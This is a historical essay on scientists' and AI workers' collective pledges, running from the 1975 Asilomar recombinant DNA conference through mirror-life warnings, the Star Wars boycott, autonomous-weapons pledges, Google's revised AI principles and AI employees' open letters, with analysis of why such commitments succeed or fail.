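The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose about 150 scientists to attend, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, who had signed the letter, warned in his opening talk that if the people in the room could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

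For two days agreement looked unlikely. A working group proposed detailed restrictions on plasmid experiments, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried about its recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without such restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Anderson asked the working group's members which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience.

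Biological containment made a compromise easier because both scientists who wanted to continue their work and those who feared an escape could support it. Besides keeping microbes in with airlocks and filters, researchers could use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge argued for the idea so energetically that a group of virus specialists stayed up that night and drafted a safer design by morning.

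On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how an injured worker might sue. One suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to unite and finish what they had begun.

The organisers wrote a statement overnight and handed it out on the last morning. Brenner suggested testing opinion on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and nearly everyone agreed. Just before lunch Berg called a vote on the whole text. One participant counted about four hands against, but by their own later accounts or those of others, five people voted no. They included Watson and Cohen, two of the eleven signers of the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Anderson explained years later that he voted yes because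 he had not had time to consider the issues and so could not be completely negative. The near-unanimous vote therefore overstates how far the participants agreed on the details.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
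|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that swap genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | DNA from cold-blooded animals, in the safest available host |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened hosts | DNA from mammals or animal viruses |
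| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts | Giving a highly virulent human pathogen resistance to more drugs |
| Not to be done yet | None judged sufficient | DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, and cultures above 10 litres that could make harmful products |

The new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976, combining four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) with three levels of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). At EK2, researchers had to use strains of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm the low survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

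The NIH substantially loosened the rules starting at the end of 1978, as no evidence of harm had appeared. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and nobody had documented a public health hazard from the technology. The fears were exaggerated, although the signers could not have known that in 1974 without doing some of the experiments they were worried about.

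### Why researchers went along

The signatories were among the scientists best placed to do the experiments, so they could meet much of their own demand by stopping work. They also controlled some of the materials. Boyer's laboratory supplied other groups with the enzyme, and according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the scientists requesting plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg told the magazine he was "really shocked".

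It also helped that few laboratories could do the work. A moratorium on a dangerous experiment fails if even one laboratory ignores it. If each laboratory has a 99 per cent chance of complying and decides independently, the chance that all of them comply is about 90 per cent with ten laboratories, 37 per cent with a hundred and less than 0.01 per cent with a thousand. In 1974 these researchers largely knew each other. Daniel Nathans and Baltimore, both signers, described the recommendations at meetings in Belgium and New York weeks before publication, so many researchers heard them together and could see how colleagues reacted.

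Funders could punish scientists they supported who broke the rules. The NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. It had less reason to pass one because scientists who wanted grants already had to follow the guidelines. But the NIH could not use funding to enforce the guidelines on a company spending its own money.

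Few companies were interested in 1974, just before there was serious money to be made, and that lack of commercial interest is probably the hardest condition to reproduce. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that commerce was closer than the usual story suggests. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, during the moratorium that both inventors had signed. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene, a team at his university broke the NIH rules by using a plasmid that the agency had not yet certified.

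The signers also asked for little. Their pause left most of molecular biology alone, and they promised a meeting at which it could end. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) quotes the organiser of a 25th-anniversary reunion. He or she reported a consensus there that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately kept to questions of safety, a choice that critics object to.

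### Who was missing

An open letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, circulated on the third day of the conference. Its signers, who included the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. The group later complained in *Gene Implantation* that scientists had appeared to act for the public's welfare although "the public was neither informed, consulted" nor educated about the issue.

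Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, criticised the choice of participants and suggested that the organisers could have sought out specialists in infectious disease and groups concerned with workers' health. He conceded that they might have lost control of the agenda with a wider guest list. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that this risk was smaller than many scientists feared. In 1976, after a public row over a planned Harvard laboratory, the city council asked for a halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents. The board recommended allowing the research under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's.

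The neglect of weapons is harder to defend. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained the threat. The Soviet Union, which sent five scientists to Asilomar, was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme and intended to use the new genetics in it. Participants might reasonably have thought diplomats had dealt with the threat, since the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. A voluntary code for open laboratories could not have stopped the Soviet programme, whoever attended.

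Berg and Singer answered the complaint about ethics by writing that leaving out the ethical and legal questions was "deliberate", partly because there was too little time and partly because applications to human beings seemed remote. Both reasons are fair for a four-day meeting, but the public was already asking about the ethics. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a letter that Kenneth Quade, a Wisconsin man, sent to Berg just before the conference, reminding him that prominent scientists had themselves called for public discussion of the moral questions. After Asilomar, the American debate moved from whether anyone should alter human heredity to how to run laboratories safely.

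### Gene-edited babies

The postponed question came back in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. In March 2019, in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, published in *Nature*, Eric Lander and 17 others asked governments not to allow any such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted internationally. The moratorium would not have covered laboratory research. Berg signed, 45 years after his first letter, as did Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR editing. Baltimore did not sign, and neither did Jennifer Doudna, another leading CRISPR pioneer, who preferred strict regulation to a moratorium.

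Conditions had changed between 1974 and 2019. Thousands of laboratories could edit genes, and He Jiankui had created gene-edited babies even though scientists at an international summit in 2015 had called doing so irresponsible. The NIH supported the 2019 call for a moratorium but had little funding to withhold, because American law already prevents it from paying for research that destroys embryos. He Jiankui had raised his own money, according to Chinese investigators. Fertility clinics can also fund themselves from patients' fees.

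Governments did not adopt the moratorium in the form the signers proposed, and many had no need to because they already had a ban. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Legal penalties probably deter clinics more than the letter does. Even so, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco company, had raised $30 million from investors to research embryo editing.

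### Mirror bacteria

The closest parallel to the 1974 letter concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural predators. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

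Like Berg, Adamala was giving up research of her own, since she had been working towards a mirror cell. Scientists debated the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium that year. The synthetic biologist John Glass, who also signed, told *Nature* that almost everyone thinks making mirror life is "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). According to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), scientists might be able to produce it in ten to thirty years.

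The field is small, depends heavily on grants, and has no market for whole mirror organisms, so the conditions of 1974 largely hold. But most of Adamala's signers have so far given up only a distant goal, whereas Berg's gave up experiments they could have done within weeks. Deciding where to stop on the way to that goal is harder. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the cell's machinery for building proteins, would make them easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Researchers disagree about whether to forbid making mirror ribosomes, and a ban would stop work that some of them are already doing.

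### The AI principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and executives to the same conference centre. They agreed on 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. Thousands of people later signed, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

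The AI principles resembled the 1974 letter in that their signers included people who ran the leading laboratories, of which there were few. But the signers did not agree to stop doing anything. One principle is that teams building AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The text doesn't specify the standards, a date or who should check. A company can rush out a model and sincerely maintain that it cut no corners, so signing commits it to almost nothing.

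The AI companies also had no common funder. They paid for their own research and expected to profit from it, so even a precise promise would have needed a law or an inspection agreement to enforce it. In August 2018 the California legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI principles in a resolution that placed no duty on any company. The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development quoted the principles and said that the planning and care they called for was not happening.

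## Pledges to refuse weapons work: Star Wars and autonomous weapons

On 12 April 1957, sixty years before the AI principles, eighteen leading West German nuclear physicists made a much more specific promise. They included Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, who had also signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government was considering tactical nuclear weapons for the new West German army, and according to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*, the physicists first tried to stop the plan in private. In the *Göttingen Declaration* (1957) they then wrote that none of them would take part "in the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons". They gave up little by refusing, because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and the army would have relied on American warheads. Parliament still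 approved nuclear-capable weapons the following March. The signers also promised to keep working on peaceful atomic energy. Lorenz, in a dissertation on the eighteen, finds that they acted together from different motives, and treats the declaration partly as public relations for nuclear physicists.

### The campus boycott of Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a shield against nuclear missiles. The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. In spring 1985 SDI's Innovative Science and Technology office, under the physicist James Ionson, began recruiting university researchers. The office received about 3,000 inquiries and advertised them as proof of academic enthusiasm.

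David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against SDI grants that May and were circulating a petition among the faculty by mid-June. Two physicists at the University of Illinois, John Kogut and Michael Weissman, started another petition, and the organisers later merged the two. In the text that the American Physical Society reproduces, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

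The signers argued that anyone who took the money would lend a university's name to SDI while its managers were looking for prestigious institutions to impress Congress. They did not expect to leave the programme short of researchers. The Cornell physicist David Mermin thought that applying for funds implied an endorsement that no disclaimer could cancel. Physics Today had reported in July 1985 that Ionson expected academic participation to bring prestige and help with Congress. Shortly before he left the job, a reporter asked him whether his office had been set up partly to win support on campuses, and he called the idea "absolute garbage", as Charles recounts in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*.

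Support was strongest in physics. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physicists on the Illinois faculty had signed. At Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics and 25 of 42 mathematicians had signed, according to the Reuters report *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. At Harvard, only about a third of the physicists had signed by October, when the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*, a column in *Optics & Photonics News*, reprints a count from that September, when 57 per cent of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed.

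These percentages are much more informative than Pauling's total of nine thousand names because anyone can count the members of a physics department, but they still depend on which departments the organisers chose. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a better check, in which the polling firm Hart Research interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent, and opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about it. But they approved, by 77 to 21 per cent, of basic laboratory research on SDI, which was roughly what the boycotters were refusing to do. Many physicists evidently opposed the shield without thinking it wrong to take the research money.

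Some critics of SDI disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina said he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution" about pressing colleagues to refuse funds. A few of the Cornell campaigners at first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. According to the university's vice-president for research, they dropped the idea because it would have set a dangerous precedent. Instead, Cornell required anyone applying for SDI money to state that the university did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity.

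### What the signers gave up

A pledge to refuse money shows commitment only if the signer might otherwise have taken it. A theorist working on black holes had little prospect of an SDI contract, and so gave up little by signing. Engineers had the most to lose. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had expressed interest in SDI contracts, and the petition won less support among engineers at Illinois than at Cornell. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an aide to the programme's director, told Physics Today that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed. He had an interest in saying so, but the pattern on the campuses is consistent with his claim.

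Staff at government and industrial laboratories wrote separately to Congress, asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research but not promising to refuse funds. They rarely chose where their money came from, so for some of them a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. The people with the most to lose by refusing were therefore largely absent from the pledge.

Signing was risky for some academics, though. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, whom Reagan had nominated to run Pentagon research, told senators that he was not keen to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". A physicist with a navy grant for work unrelated to missiles now had a reason not to sign. Elliott Lieb of Princeton expected researchers who turned the money down would probably suffer for it. The threat made each signature somewhat more convincing, but it may also have kept some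 sceptics from signing.

In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from a Pentagon panel on computing for SDI that paid him $1,000 a day. His refusal was harder to dismiss than most of the signatures. He had spent years advising the navy, so his reason could hardly be a dislike of military work. He argued that nobody could write software for the shield that anyone would have grounds to trust, since it could not be tested under real conditions before a war.

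There is no sign that SDI research money went unspent. Even if one in ten of the 3,700 faculty signers would otherwise have applied, and all 370 had been among the first 3,000 inquirers, Ionson's office would have had about 2,600 others to choose from. A boycott in these conditions can lower the quality of the applicants but cannot leave the money unspent. At Cornell, where the campaign began, the electrical engineer J. R. Shealy used SDI funds to study growing semiconductor crystals, and he regarded the programme as a way to pay for work unrelated to shooting down missiles.

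### How the Pentagon and Congress answered

SDI officials mostly avoided the physicists. At the American Physical Society's meeting in Washington in April 1986, Worden came late to one session and left early, and two of his colleagues did not show up at another. He explained that it looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI". Supporters of SDI formed a rival group under the physicist Frederick Seitz, which had about 90 members that spring.

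Congress cut Reagan's request for the programme in fiscal 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, or by 27 per cent, according to Scribner, who wrote in *The Scientist* in 1987 that SDI's political appeal had peaked. The programme still received more than the year before, so critics could claim only that its growth had slowed.

The boycott probably contributed, because it kept the administration from claiming that scientists backed the programme. But Congress also had to reduce the federal deficit under a new law, and members were angry that the administration had reinterpreted the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Scribner gives most weight to expert studies. The best known came from an American Physical Society panel, some of whose members worked at weapons laboratories. Using classified information, the panel reported in 1987 that scientists would need at least another decade of research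 to know whether laser and particle-beam weapons would work for missile defence. Legislators could learn more from this report than from the pledge, because the panel had examined the technology and some of its members might have been expected to favour it.

### Three letters on autonomous weapons

Thirty years after the Star Wars boycott, AI researchers began writing open letters about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The first two made demands on governments, and the third was a pledge. All three appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the field's oldest large meeting.

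| Letter | Signers at launch | Demand on governments | Promise by signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015, AI and robotics researchers | Over 1,700 researchers in the field and over 11,000 others | Ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | None |
| August 2017, company founders | 116 founders from 26 countries | Find a way to protect people from these weapons | None |
| July 2018, pledge | Over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals | Create strong international norms, regulations and laws | Not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons |

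*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced the 2015 letter. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which helped organise it, has since collected more than 34,000 signatures. The signers mainly argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not need rare materials or large factories, so once a major power began making them they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. Critics answer that the same cheapness makes a ban hard to enforce. The difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may be a software update, which no inspector could see from outside.

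The 2017 letter went to the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman were among the founders who signed it. They welcomed a new group of government experts, asked diplomats to redouble their efforts, and implored them "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Newspapers widely reported the letter as a call for a ban, and Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* still describes it that way, but the wording is weaker, and a founder who wanted only a code of conduct could have signed it.

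In the 2018 pledge, the signers wrote that they would hold themselves "to a high standard" because strong laws did not yet exist. They argued on moral grounds that nobody might be responsible for a killing that a machine had decided on, and on practical grounds that weapons that made killing easier and harder to trace would destabilise every country. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) noted that these signers had never before promised individually not to develop such weapons.

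The institute's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), limited the promise to systems that identify, target and kill a person when no human makes the final decision. That left out the remotely piloted drones of the time and systems that only shoot down other weapons. A signer could therefore build targeting software for an army, as long as a soldier approved each strike. Anyone could check whether a professor had taken SDI money, since the grants had a named source, but an outsider would find it much harder to establish whether a company's software ended up in a weapon that fired without approval.

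### Who signed in 2018

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* lists organisations separately from individuals. The organisations include Google DeepMind, University College London, the Canadian research institutes Mila and Vector, and the robot maker Clearpath, but not Google itself, SpaceX, Tesla, OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon. Press accounts at the time named Musk and Google's AI laboratory together, so readers could easily have assumed that all their companies had joined.

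The individual signatories include DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Suleyman. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, and dozens of Google engineers also signed. Musk's entry lists his posts at SpaceX and Tesla and his role as a co-founder of OpenAI. The affiliations only identify the signatories, so these signatures did not bind their employers.

Many other signers had nothing to give up. The list of organisations includes the Sisters of St. Francis, the California Transhumanist Party and several consultancies, none of which was likely to be asked to build autonomous weapons. Clearpath was an exception because it sold robots to military customers. In 2014 it had become the first robotics company to publicly renounce such weapons.

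DeepMind's signature became more significant after Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group in 2023. In 2018 DeepMind was a research subsidiary with few products, but the combined Google DeepMind now builds the Gemini models that Google sells to businesses and governments. Taken literally, the laboratory's promise not to "support" the use of lethal autonomous weapons would apply if a defence ministry put Gemini in one. Nobody has tested that reading, since the pledge names no one to interpret or enforce it.

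### Google's change of principles

In June 2018, a month before the pledge, Google published principles for AI after employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, which included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. The list was broader than the pledge because it also covered weapons under human control, but Google could change it at any time.

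Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons from its website on 4 February 2025, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). This is close to the Pentagon's policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not forbid autonomous weapons.

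Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge, defended the change in a blog post written with James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". Their reasoning matches that of the three firms in the first section, with the added worry that a company holding back leaves the technology to others with fewer scruples.

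Deleting the list did not break the 2018 pledge, because Google had never signed it and Hassabis can support military AI while still opposing weapons that kill without a human decision. But the list was the only public rule that would have stopped Google from building such a weapon, and Hassabis, who had signed the pledge, helped to explain why the list was removed. Google and the pledge's signers made their promises when refusing weapons work required little sacrifice. The protests over Project Maven had made military work embarrassing for Google, and there was little demand for language models in war. When the demand came, Google withdrew its list, which was easier to withdraw than the pledge.

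### Musk's drones and Anthropic's refusal

Musk signed all three letters. In February 2026 his companies SpaceX and xAI entered a secretive Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that respond to voice commands, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The Decoder reported that the contest was worth $100 million and that its later phases included finding and attacking targets. OpenAI, which had not signed the pledge, also took part, but only to turn speech into instructions.

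Whether Musk has broken his word depends on what the drones do after the order. If a person picks each target by voice, a human still makes the final decision, and the contest falls outside the press release's definition. If the operator orders a swarm to attack an area and the drones choose whom to hit, the system is what the signers promised not to develop. The Pentagon has not published enough to settle the question. Musk's signature made the contest a news story, and reporters compared it with his words from 2018, but the embarrassment did not keep his companies out of the contest.

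Anthropic, an AI company founded three years after the pledge, faced much more serious consequences for a narrower refusal. The Pentagon wanted to use commercial models on classified networks without restrictions set by their makers. Anthropic asked for guarantees that its models would not run autonomous weapons without human oversight or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation. The dispute may have won Anthropic some customers, but a company indifferent to the restrictions would probably have dropped them long before going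 to court. Its refusal is therefore better evidence of commitment than any signature on the 2018 pledge.

### The talks in Geneva

The demands on governments have fared little better. When the pledge came out, 26 countries supported some kind of ban. By the CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted new law. The letters probably helped make the subject respectable, but campaign groups had been lobbying diplomats since 2013, and the use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine made the problem hard to ignore.

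The CCW decides by consensus, so each of its 128 members has a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the week. Most states at first supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a vaguely defined "framework protocol", and later for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

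States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it will have any legal force. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a treaty by 2026. Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement". The United States had worked alongside Russia to weaken the text, and *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel as a third opponent of binding rules.

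Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one without the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of both. Such a treaty could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and their makers harder to finance, but governments can withdraw when they feel threatened. Five European countries on or near Russia's border, including Poland and Finland, decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty.

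## Employees' letters about their own employers

A protest by Google's staff led the company to publish a list of things it would not do with AI, which it deleted in 2025. Employees writing to their employer have more leverage than scientists writing to a president, because the company needs their work and they can withdraw it. Their leverage is greater when they are hard to replace, when they act together and when the request is easy for the company to grant. The letters AI company staff wrote between 2018 and 2026 differ widely in these respects.

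| Letter | Main demand | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, April 2018 | Cancel Project Maven and never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 | About 5% |
| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | Replace the board and bring back Sam Altman | 747 | 97% |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Let staff speak openly about risks | 13, of whom 5 were current staff | Under 1% of OpenAI |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | 796 at Google, 98 at OpenAI | 0.4% of Google, under 5% of OpenAI |
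| Google staff, April 2026 | Refuse all classified military work | Over 600, later about 1,000 | 0.3%, later 0.5% |

### Project Maven

Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 staff wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to enforce a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They also argued that Microsoft and Amazon's participation did not make the work "any less risky for Google", because Google's history and its reach into billions of lives set it apart (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

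More than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter by the time The New York Times reported on it, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The total later passed 4,000, when Google's parent company had more than 80,000 employees.

Google first answered that its work was "non-offensive". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*, a spokesman added that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain itself. More than a dozen employees resigned, according to Asaro. In early June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Casilli (2018), one of the academics who had signed a letter supporting the staff, pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not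 weaponizing* that Google still intended to work with the military.

Google could grant the request at little cost. Its managers valued the contract at about $9 million, less than 0.01 per cent of the parent company's revenue the year before, although leaked emails showed that the sales team hoped for much more. Machine-learning specialists were scarce. A dozen employees had resigned, and the four thousand signatures suggested that more might follow.

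The result eroded within a few years, and the ban on weapons lasted less than seven. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), so the Pentagon lost little. Google dropped a bid for a $10 billion military cloud contract in 2018, but by the end of 2022 it had a share of the $9 billion contract that replaced it. It later supplied its Gemini models to three million Pentagon staff, according to The Next Web.

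The Maven protest continued to affect Google's reputation in 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who campaigned inside the company that year, quotes a New York Times report from March that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had pulled out of Maven in 2018. The protest also changed how Google managed its staff. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, recalled in Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

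### The OpenAI board

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter to the directors, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their warning that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary, to be run by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former president. They would leave "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. Microsoft had assured the signers that it had jobs for all of them.

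Altman was chief executive again within five days. Three of the four directors left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter, as Mobile World Live reported. The signers had asked all four to resign, but Adam D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, one of the two people they had suggested as directors, became chair. Altman still runs the company three years later.

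An employee who leaves alone usually gives up salary and shares and changes nothing. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff removed most of the cost of leaving, and each signer could see from the rising count how many colleagues would go too. This made the threat easy to believe, and nobody had to carry it out. In their letter, the staff accused the directors of telling OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission", which was to make advanced AI benefit everyone. A board that believed this could have ignored a walkout if the staff had left for many different employers. But the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the directors would have had no say over it.

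The signatures are much weaker evidence of what the staff thought of Altman. Some signers were surely loyal to him. Others had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. OpenAI's executives had already recommended that the board resign, so signing did not set anyone against their manager. With 97 per cent of the company on the list, it was probably more awkward to be one of the 23 who had not signed than to sign. The Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that it could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

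### A right to warn

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

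The signers argued that AI companies know things about the dangers of their systems that governments do not, and that confidentiality agreements stop staff from revealing them. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were legal. They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away pay that staff had already earned
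- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The signers accepted that staff should try the anonymous route first, once it existed.

OpenAI had already granted much of the first request. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had refused to make it, though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. That made his refusal a more costly signal than his signature a few weeks later.

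Google employees still seem to face pressure not to criticise the company. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"), reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that in principle she was not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She also described colleagues who feared retaliation. Google responded that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

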